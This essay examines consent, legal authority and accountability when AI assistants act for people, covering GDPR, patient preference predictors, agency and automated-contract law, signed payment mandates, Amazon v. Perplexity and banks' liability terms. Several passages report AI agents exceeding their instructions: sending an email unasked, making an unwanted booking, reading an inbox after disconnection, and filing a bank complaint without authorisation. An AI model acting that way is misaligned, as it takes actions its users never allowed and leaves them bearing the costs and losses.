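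UK Biobank tells volunteers about such limits in advance. They can ask for no further contact, no further access to their health records, or no further use of their data and samples, but the biobank can't remove their data from analyses that researchers have finished. Ana's assistant could give her a similar warning before the interview. It could also wait a day before doing anything irreversible, and keep a list of every company that received her profile so that it can tell them if she withdraws.

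### People nobody asked

*Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) describes a hypothetical designer, Maya, who builds an AI version of herself from her emails, meeting transcripts, calendar and past decisions. Her colleagues start treating the twin as Maya for routine purposes. Much of the content of those emails and transcripts came from her colleagues, who never agreed to its use in the twin, and Maya can't consent for them.

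Ana's assistant will run into the same difficulty as soon as it reads her email. Suppose her sister writes that she is getting divorced and is short of money. The assistant might keep more of Ana's savings in cash in case Ana wants to help, which is much how Ana would use the email herself. But if it stores the sister's troubles in a profile that a lender can see, it exposes information that wasn't Ana's to share.

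Nobody could get consent from everyone an action affects. If the assistant outbids another buyer for a bicycle, that buyer loses out but had no right to be asked. Consent matters when the action intrudes on something the other person has a right to control, such as her private information, home or money. In other cases, people are still entitled to honesty and fair dealing. Participants in the 2024 forum were more willing to let agents help with real-life relationships when the other person had been informed. Informing the sister is weaker than asking for her consent, but if she knows that an assistant reads Ana's email, she can decide to phone instead.

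### The test in European data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". The person must express it through a statement or a clear affirmative action, so silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. A company must be able to prove that she consented, and must make withdrawing as easy as agreeing. Withdrawal doesn't make the earlier use of her data unlawful. A company that relies on consent to use sensitive data, such as data about health or political opinions, needs explicit consent. The regulation's preamble allows people to consent to whole areas of scientific research, but has no similar allowance for personal assistants.

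Ana's interview might pass this test without settling the main question, which is whether she authorised a transfer. The test concerns the processing of personal data, while authorisation depends on contract and payments law. She could validly agree to let the assistant analyse her accounts without agreeing to let it move any money. The provider may not need her consent to use the data, since the GDPR recognises five other legal grounds, including that the processing is necessary to perform a contract with her. Her consent can't supply a legal ground for using her sister's data.

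Companies don't always respect a refusal. In *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* (Woollaston, 2026), the privacy company Privado reports that 56% of the sites it examined in Europe kept tracking people who had rejected cookies, up from 52% before Google removed one of its privacy controls in June. Privado has a commercial interest in the problem, but its finding suggests that auditors should test an agent by refusing permission for an action and checking whether the agent takes it anyway.

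### A patient who can no longer decide

Unlike Ana, the woman in the opening case of *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) can't be asked again. S, aged 26, has a cardiac arrest that causes a severe brain injury. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state, kept alive by a feeding tube. She left no advance directive, a document stating which treatments a person would want, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

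In many countries, the family of a patient who cannot decide for herself should follow the standard of substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question, what the patient would decide if she could, and a moral claim, that others should follow that decision. A systematic review found that families mispredicted the patient's choice in about a third of cases, and Earp and colleagues put their accuracy only slightly above chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best. Many relatives also find the responsibility of deciding very distressing.

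In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical aid called the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, their values and the treatments they would want in imaginary medical situations. A model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would choose. For S, it might predict that most women of her age and background would refuse the feeding tube.

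Critics objected that this wouldn't respect S even if accurate, because it would ignore her own reasons. Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version in response. They would train a language model further on material by or about the patient, such as emails, medical records and answers to questionnaires, ideally with permission she gave while she was well. The model would predict which treatment she would want, how she would want the decision made, and how sure she would be.

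*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) tested models on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. The models predicted with up to 70.6% accuracy whether a person would want resuscitation, and did better than the people's partners. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who had criticised the personalised predictor, helped build them. But these models learned from survey and health data, not from emails, and the 70.6% figure is hard to judge without knowing how accurate it would be to predict the more popular answer for everyone.

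Language models have reached similar or higher figures. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng reports that GPT-4 predicted people's choices between treatments with about 70% accuracy. Its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* gives 86.7% agreement between people and an early prototype that some of the proposal's authors are developing. That figure would be weaker evidence of accuracy if participants saw the system's suggestion before deciding.

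All such tests rely on people who can still answer, and serious illness may change what they want. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. Nobody can check a prediction against what S wants now. Even if she recovered, her answer might differ from the one she would have given before.

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that a personalised patient preference predictor (P4) fails in one of the two ways the title names. If a patient wrote something relevant, her family and doctors should read it themselves, because training removes information about whether she was joking, whom she was talking to and how long ago she wrote it. If she wrote nothing relevant, the model will rely on patterns from other people and express them in her style. Marchegiani would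 instead use AI to search her records and show the family her exact words, with dates and context.

*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) replies to many earlier critics that predictors should be compared with relatives who also guess badly, and that some patients have no relatives to ask. It suggests that a model could justify a prediction by citing an old email in which a man wrote that he would never want to live unable to communicate. That example rather supports Marchegiani, because the family could read the email themselves. The case for a predictor is stronger when a patient left many weak clues and no clear statement, since a model might weigh hundreds of clues more consistently than an exhausted husband would. Even then, the family would need to know that the evidence was weak.

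Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that families and doctors might feel bound, or even be legally bound, to follow an accurate predictor when they believe something else would be better for the patient. Earp and colleagues want families to be free to ignore the prediction and hospitals to have policies that keep people responsible for the decision.

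Some people describe these predictors as a way to respect the patient's autonomy, so the kind of consent they could provide needs to be clear.

| Kind of consent | What the person has done | In S's case |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | She agrees now | Impossible |
| Prior | She agreed earlier, in terms that cover the present situation | She left no directive |
| Hypothetical | Nothing; others conclude that she would agree | The most that anyone can offer |

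Hypothetical consent gives other people a reason to decide one way, but it isn't really consent, because the person hasn't done anything. That reason matters in S's case because nobody can ask her, and continuing to feed her is as much a decision as stopping. It doesn't apply to Ana, because an assistant that is 95% sure she would approve a transfer still doesn't have her approval and can message her to ask.

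Earp and colleagues move even further from consent by asking the predictor to identify the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values. They would not withhold an intravenous drug merely because a fear of needles had once made her refuse it. A doctor would have had to respect that refusal while she had capacity, so a predictor built this way may recommend something she would never have agreed to, even if it may be the kindest course for someone who can no longer speak.

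The model may be most useful if people use it while they are well. Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion that the model draft an advance directive, which the person then corrects and approves. Once she has read and signed the prediction, it becomes prior consent, and correcting the draft lets her catch the model's mistakes while she still can. This would not help S now, and its benefit to others may be limited. Earp and colleagues cite a review that found no evidence that such planning influences end-of-life decisions, so hospitals would also have to make sure that doctors find and follow the directive.

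## Authority: when the system's act counts as the person's own

Consent makes an act permissible towards the person who gives it, so if Ana consents to a transfer, the assistant doesn't wrong her by making it. Whether the fund company on the other side can hold her to the deal depends instead on the assistant's authority, which makes its act binding on her towards others, as if she had done it herself.

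Consent and authority usually go together, but either can exist alone. If Ana tells her assistant in a private chat to buy a bicycle, the assistant has her consent, but a seller who can't see the chat may sensibly refuse to deal with it. Ana can also end up owing money for something she never agreed to, because the law sometimes protects a seller who relied on the assistant's appearing to have authority.

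### Actual and apparent authority

Lawyers worked out the rules of authority for human agents. Suppose Ana asks her friend Ben to look after her savings. Ben has actual authority to do whatever he reasonably believes she wants, judging from what she has said and done. He has apparent authority to do whatever a fund company he deals with reasonably believes she has allowed, as long as that belief comes from Ana's conduct and not just from Ben's word.

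Suppose Ana tells a company in writing that Ben handles her account, then privately tells him to move no more than €2,000 a month. He moves €5,000. Ben has no actual authority to do this, but the company doesn't know about the limit, so he has apparent authority and the transfer binds Ana. She can claim her loss from Ben. If she had never written to the company, the transfer wouldn't bind her, and the company would have to pursue Ben instead. Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. If Ana dismisses Ben, the company may go on relying on him until it has reason to know he was dismissed.

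Software can't take Ben's place, because a legal agent is a person or company that agrees to act for someone else, owes that person duties, and can be sued for breaking them. A program can't agree to anything and has no money to pay damages. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, therefore treats programs as instruments of the people who use them.

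Applied strictly, the tool theory is harsher on Ana than the rules about Ben are. A court can ask whether Ben exceeded his instructions, but the theory doesn't treat the assistant as a second person who could exceed them, so everything the assistant does counts as Ana's own act. Several recent proposals try to soften this result.

### Automated contracts in law

American law has long accepted contracts made by machines. By 2021, every state except New York had adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Ohio's version, which appears in Trellis' *Automated transaction*, allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual "was aware of or reviewed" what they did. Despite the name, the Act's official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool. The Act lets a person undo some of her mistakes in dealing with another party's system, such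 as typing 11 instead of 1 on a site that gives her no chance to correct it. It has no such rule for mistakes made by her own system, so she would have to rely on general contract law.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed that gap in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. The Model Law is a template and binds nobody until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it treats an automated action as the act of whoever uses the system for that purpose. The accompanying guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) lists factors for identifying that person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Ana needn't have known about the particular step, and her surprise alone is no defence.

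Article 8, which countries may leave out, adds an exception. The seller can't rely on an action by Ana's assistant if she could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. If the assistant orders 400 suitcases for a weekend away, the seller ought to suspect an error, and the exception probably applies. If it orders one suitcase in a size she dislikes, the seller has no reason to suspect an error and the contract stands, though a European shopper can usually return an online purchase within 14 days. Systems that infer what people want will often make the second kind of mistake, buying something plausible that doesn't suit the person, and Article 8 will rarely protect against it.

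The European Law Institute, an association of legal scholars and practitioners, published model rules on consumers' digital assistants in May 2025. Article 6 would require suppliers to let consumers confirm the assistant's actions, object to them, or opt out. Article 22 would limit a consumer's responsibility when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (European Law Institute, 2025) records two critics. Sophia Tang, a law professor, worried about fairness to traders when assistants behave unpredictably, and doubted that calling assistants tools really departs from agency theory. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, thought some provisions might be rigid enough to hold back innovation. Tang's doubt about the label seems right, because a court deciding whether an act went beyond what the consumer could expect is again asking something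 very like whether the assistant exceeded its authority.

These rules are also only a model. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) expect legislation to take time, and their May 2026 working draft, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, offers contract terms for businesses to use in the meantime. The European Law Institute hasn't yet approved the draft, which is part of a joint project with UNCITRAL that runs until March 2027, according to the institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*.

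The draft offers three definitions of an unexpected outcome, and the choice among them can determine who pays. Suppose a café's contract with a coffee supplier allows automated orders of up to 200 kg a week. The owner sets her own system to order at most 50 kg, but it orders 120 kg.

- If "unexpected" means outside the limits in the contract, the order stands.
- If it means outside the limits the user set, the café can escape the order.
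- If it means something the parties could not reasonably have expected, the result depends on what the system is like and what the contract lets it do.

Relying on the user's own settings protects the café most, but it makes the supplier bear the risk of a limit it couldn't see. The law of apparent authority does the opposite, as Ana found with Ben. One version of the terms would also require the café to object promptly or lose the right to object. A similar rule for consumers would do little to help those who don't read their assistants' logs.

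### Signed mandates, step by step

The supplier would not have this difficulty if it could see the limit before accepting the order. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, is an attempt to show sellers such limits. Working groups at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, are continuing to standardise it, according to AP2's website. AP2 relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key.

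Suppose Ana wants a "sustainable" carry-on suitcase for under €200 and won't be around when the assistant finds one. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase works as follows:

1. The assistant decides what Ana means and drafts two "open" mandates. The checkout mandate describes what it may buy, here a carry-on suitcase made from recycled materials. The payment mandate sets the €200 budget and names her card. Both contain the assistant's public key, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
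2. A trusted screen shows Ana the mandates, and she signs them. Ordinary code must run this screen, because a language model might misdescribe what she is signing.
3. The assistant chooses a suitcase, and the shop signs a checkout that fixes the item and the price.
4. The assistant signs "closed" versions of both mandates with its own key. Each contains a hash of the checkout, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the item or the price.
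5. The company that holds Ana's card details checks the payment mandate and releases a means of payment. The shop checks the checkout mandate and completes the sale.
6. The shop and its payment processor return receipts, which can later serve as evidence in a dispute.

If Ana is present, the process is shorter, and she signs the finished checkout shown on the trusted screen. Many articles still use the names from an earlier version of AP2, in which the "intent mandate" held her conditions and the "cart mandate" recorded approval of a particular basket.

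The shop can check that the conditions have a valid signature, that the assistant asking to buy is the one named in the mandate, and that this suitcase meets every condition. It doesn't have to learn how much Ana was willing to spend, because the budget goes to the payment companies. This is like Ana's letter to the fund company about Ben, except that the limit is included, so a seller who checks it can't later claim not to have known about the limit.

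The weak point is that AP2 lets a seller accept a signature from a provider on a trusted list instead of the user's own. The seller then has only the provider's word that Ana agreed, which matters if she and the provider later disagree about whether she did.

### Approving every purchase

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026 for American Pro subscribers, requires approval before each purchase rather than open-ended permission. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as a fingerprint or Face ID. This creates a record of what the user authorised (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa*, 2026). The card network then issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one.

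Requiring approval for each purchase gives the agent clear authority for only that purchase. The agent therefore can't buy a cheap ticket at three in the morning while its user is asleep. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, calls an agent with this restriction "a faster checkout button". That understates its usefulness, because the agent still searches and compares, which takes most of the time in many purchases. Wagman expects the restriction to go, and Fortune reported in June that Visa also expects people to approve most agent purchases only at first.

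### What a signature proves

Wagman argues mainly that a signature can prove what someone authorised but not that the agent understood her. In Wagman's example, a family asks for a holiday within a $5,000 budget. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The family authorised every payment, and every seller delivered what the agent ordered.

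AP2 does not solve this problem, because working out what the user wants is outside the protocol. Ana's assistant turned "sustainable" into "made from recycled materials" before anyone signed anything. If she meant a suitcase that would last 20 years, the suitcase would be wrong even though every signature was valid.

But Wagman's claim is too strong for conditions that a mandate states exactly. If the family had signed a mandate with the holiday dates, and the airline had checked it, the wrong flights would have failed the check. Signing can also settle an interpretation. If Ana reads "made from recycled materials" and signs, she has accepted that meaning, even if it wasn't quite what she had in mind. Her signature is decent evidence that the assistant understood her on points specific enough to test and few enough to read, but no evidence about choices the mandate leaves open.

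Ana's mandate should state the conditions whose breach would hurt her most, and the assistant should ask her about the rest, because she won't read a document that tries to cover everything she wants. Wagman similarly wants mandates to include the user's priorities, the trade-offs she accepts and when the agent must check with her.

### A mandate for Ana

A mandate for Ana's savings might look like this.

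| Part | What Ana signs | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Help my savings keep up with rising prices. I don't expect to need the money before 2036." | A person reviewing the assistant's decisions |
| Limits | "Move up to €2,000 a month between the four funds I have listed. Keep €5,000 in the deposit account. Leave my pension alone and pay nobody else." | Her bank, before each transfer |
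| Trade-offs | "I'll give up some growth to avoid a large fall. If two funds are equally risky, choose the cheaper one." | An auditor, in part |
| When to ask | "Ask before anything that has an exit charge, creates a tax bill or ties up my money, before any shareholder vote, and whenever these instructions conflict." | Her bank, for exit charges; only the assistant, for conflicts |
| Expiry | "30 June 2027." | Her bank |
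| Revocation | "I can cancel in the app or by phoning my bank. Completed transfers stand." | Her bank, once it knows |

In March, the assistant moves €1,500 from one listed fund to another that is equally risky and cheaper. The move has no exit charge, creates no tax bill and is the only transfer that month. The mandate covers it, so Ana can't call the transfer unauthorised, even if the new fund falls the next day. If the assistant had tried to move €2,500, the bank should have refused.

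In April, the assistant has to choose between two other listed funds. One has returned 5% a year on average but lost 12% in its worst year. The other has returned 3.5% and lost 6%. Ana said she would give up "some growth" to avoid "a large fall", but that doesn't establish whether she would risk losing twice as much for an extra 1.5% a year. The assistant should ask her. If it doesn't notice that her answer leaves this open and puts €2,000 into the first fund, the transfer passes every check the bank can run, and Ana is bound by it in her dealings with the fund company. She has a complaint only against the provider.

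A numerical limit would have settled the April case. After asking Ana, the assistant could propose a new limit for her to sign, such as "no fund that has lost more than 10% in a year". Her mandate would then improve with each hard case, though it would also get longer.

Revocation needs the most care in practice. If Ana cancels in the app and her bank doesn't hear of it, the bank may keep honouring a mandate that looks valid, just as the fund company could go on relying on Ben. The provider should have to tell the bank at once, and giving the mandate an early expiry date limits the damage if the provider fails to do so.

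### Entering someone else's service

A mandate shows a shop that the assistant acts for Ana, but the shop may still not want it there. Steele (2026) notes in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that some retailers and service providers ban AI agents. Some banks turn them away too. Amazon v. Perplexity is the leading American case on whether a customer's permission is enough.

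The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a browser whose Assistant can shop from a user's Amazon account. Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products weren't authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to protected computers.

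In March 2026, a trial court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon while the case continued. It held that the Assistant needed Amazon's authorisation, even if customers had given theirs, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the order. It concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help, so Perplexity probably hadn't broken the law. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to the trial court.

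The appeals court's reasoning fits the tool theory, and it disadvantages users. If the Assistant's visit to Amazon counts as the customer's own, she cannot easily argue that a purchase it made there does not.

The court also limited its ruling to the facts before it and set no broader principles for AI agents, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*. The ruling concerns computer-fraud law, so it doesn't decide whether customers who use the Assistant break Amazon's terms of service, or whether Amazon may block the Assistant by technical means. The court stressed that the Assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and "cannot operate wholly independently", in a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). A court could well treat an agent differently if it shops from its provider's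 cloud computer while Ana sleeps, because it looks less like a tool she is using.

There is a good case for treating the customer's permission as enough. Ana may use whatever browser she likes, and a shop that could veto her assistant could favour its own, which Amazon sells. But her permission covers only her own account, and agents can affect other people. According to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, Amazon says that the Assistant creates privacy weaknesses and that AI traffic forces it to filter out false advertising views before billing advertisers. These are better reasons to set conditions on agents than to exclude them all.

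One reasonable condition is that an agent should identify itself as an agent, which would also protect its user. A shop that believes it is dealing with Ana in person won't ask what her assistant is authorized to do, so it can't notice when the assistant exceeds that authority. Under Article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law, Ana can escape an order she didn't expect only if the seller should have known that she didn't expect it, which is harder for her to show if the assistant hid that it was an agent.

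## Accountability: who must explain and who must pay

When Ana's assistant chooses badly within its mandate, she can complain only to its provider. Her complaint will achieve little unless someone can make the provider explain what happened and pay if it was at fault.

In 2007, the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a regulator, a bank's disputes team or, for a public body that acts on mass consultation, the voters. A provider isn't accountable in this sense if it publishes a report but takes no questions, or if it answers every question but never has to change anything.

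Causation, blame and liability are separate matters. Suppose the assistant moves €2,000 into a fund that charges Ana €150 to leave. Her interview answer helped cause the loss, but she did nothing wrong by giving it. The developer deserves some blame if it never tested how the assistant handles exit charges, but may deserve none if it tested carefully. Liability is a legal duty to pay, and it can fall on someone blameless, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake. The provider should have to explain the transfer in any case, because otherwise nobody can tell who was to blame or who should pay.

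### Too little responsibility, or too much for the wrong person

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap. We normally hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they understood it well enough and could control it. Nobody can fully predict a machine that changes with experience, so it may be unfair to blame either its maker or its operator, which would leave nobody responsible.

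Ana fits this description, since she neither foresaw the transfer nor controlled it. The provider fits it badly. It couldn't have predicted this particular transfer, but it chose to let the system act when 80% sure, knowing that the system would sometimes be wrong. A drug company is in a similar position when it knows how often a side effect occurs but not which patients will suffer it.

Companies can still create a gap by failing to decide who is responsible. In the simulated crisis that Vogel's organisation ran, the imaginary company's contracts with its suppliers didn't cover who was responsible for an agent's errors. Its staff also assumed somebody was overseeing the agents, but nobody had that job.

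In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, a human operator with little real control can wrongly take the blame. This protects the system and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One example is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised, but much of the public discussion afterwards was about pilot error.

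Those pilots had controls, whereas Ana only answered questions. She becomes a moral crumple zone if someone formally makes it her duty to supervise the assistant without giving her the means to do it. Several American banks gave their customers such a duty in November 2026.

### "The system did what you asked"

A provider's obvious defence against Ana's complaint is that she asked for safe growth, the assistant bought a fund that offers it, and people are responsible for what happens when they get what they ask for.

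The claim that she asked for it leaves out the provider's part in her answer. The provider chose to ask whether she wanted to "keep her savings safe" instead of how large a loss she could bear. She was also describing herself and may not have been asking for any action.

It is also doubtful that the assistant did what Ana asked, since the provider's software had to interpret "safe growth". She never mentioned exit charges, so the software used a default. The provider could have made it avoid funds with exit charges or ask her about them, but let it treat her silence as permission to choose those funds.

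A request doesn't excuse the person carrying it out from taking care. Someone who orders the hottest curry on the menu is responsible if they find it too hot, but someone who asks a builder for more light in the kitchen isn't responsible if the builder removes a supporting wall.

The defence does work in some cases, and it is stronger the more of the decision the user made. If Ana names the fund and the amount, sees a clear warning about the exit charge and goes ahead, the provider bears little responsibility. The same is true if the assistant asks when she will need the money and she forgets to mention the house she is buying in the spring.

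Some honest mistakes are inevitable, because an assistant can't ask about everything and users dislike assistants that try. But the provider decides which questions to leave out and benefits when its product feels effortless, so it has a weak case for passing the whole cost of those mistakes to the user.

### The dispute over bank accounts

In the autumn of 2026, American banks began setting out in their terms who is accountable for what AI agents do with customer accounts. Meta's Muse could read balances and holdings through the financial technology company Plaid, and some people also gave agents their bank passwords. On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside agents from customer accounts because they were too risky for clients and for the bank (Hong, *'You don't want rogue agents'*, 2026). JPMorgan executives also warned that customers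 could be liable if an agent using their password did something they didn't want (EconoTimes, *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money*, 2026).

Citi, Bank of America and Schwab took the same position within a week. All four firms still let approved services read balances, and Schwab was blocking Muse dozens of times a week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Bank of America said it would keep its limits until it had worked out who is liable for payments an AI authorises. It also wanted a person to approve any money leaving an account.

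The banks had a financial motive too. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) cites an estimate by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and that paying 3% on them would cost the banks $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined earnings. Agents that moved idle cash to better accounts could force the banks to pay that interest. The chief executive of Wells Fargo called this fear overblown because customers can already switch easily online, according to the Chinese news report *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (财联社, 2026).

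Letting agents read accounts but not move money serves both motives, so the policy doesn't show which mattered more. A bank worried only about security had other options, such as the one Germany's Scalable Capital chose in August. It let customers trade through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok if they approved each trade, but didn't let the assistants make payments or withdraw money.

On 22 October, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that unvetted agents were already inside American bank accounts. Customers had given the agents their login details, and some agents appeared to have exceeded their instructions. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. The White House adviser David Sacks replied that customers had shared their data willingly and that the incidents were "in no way cyberattacks". His reply doesn't address whether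 agents exceeded their instructions. Sharing a password doesn't imply agreement to an agent phoning a bank to file a complaint without authorisation, as one had done.

PNC changed its terms on 18 November, Citi did so in the same week, and Citizens emailed its customers a similar warning. The Korean news article *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) describes Citi's clause. If a customer gives an agent her login details, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorised by her, even if the agent misunderstands her or goes beyond what she allowed. If the details leak, Citi also treats whatever the thief does as authorised. Citi accepts no duty to check the agent's actions against her instructions and makes her responsible for monitoring the agent. This extra liability doesn't apply to agents that Citi itself provides.

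PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reported a similar change on 24 November. Wells Fargo's terms make customers responsible for their AI agents' transactions, even those they didn't want or intend.

American consumer law may not allow all of this. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers, in many cases to $50 if she quickly reports a lost or stolen card or password. A contract can't waive her rights under the Act. Whether the banks can enforce their terms therefore depends on whether an agent's transfers count as unauthorised.

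Under the official interpretation of Regulation E, which implements the Act, a customer who gives someone access to her account is fully liable if that person exceeds her permission, until she tells the bank to stop the access. This favours the banks when an agent overspends. But the interpretation's examples are people, such as relatives and co-workers, and no court or regulator appears to have applied it to an AI agent, according to 송.

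Citi's position on hackers looks weaker. The customer gave her password to the agent, not the thief. Under the same interpretation, carelessness such as writing a PIN on a card doesn't increase her liability. Citi's clause makes an exception where the law provides otherwise, so a court might decline to apply it. The clause could still save the bank money, because a customer who reads that she is responsible may never make a claim.

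Meta wouldn't tell Fortune whether Muse could still help with people's finances if more banks blocked it. Instead, it pointed to Poppy, a protocol it is developing with the AI company Sierra. Poppy would let an agent identify itself to a business and get the customer's permission. This would help with the banks' complaint that they can't tell an agent from a customer, but it wouldn't determine who pays.

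Officials have been divided. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that AI labs should get no immunity from liability, arguing that making developers responsible for their products was the best way to ensure safety. Financial regulators privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, according to Albu, though some officials thought the law on authorisation and liability might need clarifying. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that in early December the state began examining whether big banks were unfairly shifting agents' losses to customers. California was already moving to fill the gap left by Washington's retreat from consumer financial oversight, as PYMNTS described in August.

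### California's bar on blaming the AI

Under a California rule in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm also can't defend itself by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. If Ana's provider were sued there, it could not use the defence that the assistant chose the fund on its own.

Under the law, Ana would still have to prove her claim, and the provider could still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that she was partly at fault. The provider could still use "The system did what you asked" to argue about her share of the fault. The law also covers people who use AI, so if the assistant harmed someone else on Ana's behalf, she couldn't blame its autonomy either.

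A federal proposal from Senators Hawley and Murphy would go further in one respect, by extending anti-hacking law to developers and operators whose agents recklessly cause damage.

### How long mistakes stay hidden

Jason Yeh's unwanted restaurant booking is one of several reported cases of an assistant exceeding its instructions. The investor Katie Jacobs Stanton said that the same assistant, Instinct, sent an email for her without asking. Another tester disconnected her account but still received a summary of her inbox hours later. These are press reports about a few users, so they can't show how common such failures are.

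Vogel cites a broader count by the security firm Manifold, which lists 59 incidents involving agents since July 2025. The median incident took 70 days to come to light, and security controls detected only 11 of the 59. Forty-two became public in the last four months of the count, possibly because agents were failing more often, more people were using them, or more people were looking for failures.

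The true delay is probably longer than 70 days, because the count leaves out incidents that nobody has discovered yet. It also probably misses small errors, such as a fund that is a slightly poor fit for Ana. People can lose legal protection because of a delay. American consumers who take more than 60 days to report an unauthorised transfer shown on a bank statement can face unlimited liability for later transfers that prompt reporting would have prevented.

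### Who should pay for the wrong holiday

Wagman's family authorised every payment for a holiday on the wrong weekend, and every merchant delivered. That makes their case harder than one involving a stolen password. A duty of loyalty wouldn't help them either, because the agent made an honest mistake. Suppose the family loses $2,000 on the flights.

Under a user-pays rule, the family bears the loss, while under a provider-pays rule the company behind the agent refunds it. A third rule puts the loss on the cheapest avoider, the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in a 1970 book on accidents.

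Some invented figures show how the incentives differ. Suppose the agent gets the dates wrong in one booking in 50 and each error costs $2,000, so the expected loss is $40 per booking. The provider could make the agent confirm the dates, which would cost $1 per booking, including the family's time. The family could instead check the whole itinerary, which would take $15 worth of its time. Either check would catch 90% of the errors and reduce the expected loss to $4.

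| Rule | Likely precaution | Average cost per booking, including the remaining losses |
|---|---|---|
| User pays, and the family trusts the agent | None | $40 |
| User pays, and the family is careful | The family checks the itinerary | $19 |
| Provider pays | The agent confirms the dates | $5 |
| Cheapest avoider pays | The agent confirms the dates | $5, plus the cost of deciding who could have avoided the error |

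The user-pays rule works worst here because it puts the loss on the party that would find it harder to prevent. The family may not even try to prevent it, since it can't see how often the agent makes mistakes. The rule works better when only the user has the relevant information. If a grandmother can't climb stairs and nobody mentions it when the agent asks about special needs, the family could have prevented the bad booking most easily.

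The table leaves out dishonest and careless users, so the provider-pays rule looks as good as the cheapest-avoider rule. A family that typed the wrong dates or changed its mind could demand a refund. The provider would then raise its prices for everyone or protect itself by constantly asking users questions.

The cheapest-avoider rule handles both cases fairly, but arguing about who could have avoided a $2,000 loss might cost more than $2,000. A workable compromise would make the provider pay unless its records show that the user specified or knowingly approved the detail that went wrong. This would give providers a reason to keep good records, but also to add approval screens that people tap through, so a tap on a crowded screen shouldn't count as knowing approval.

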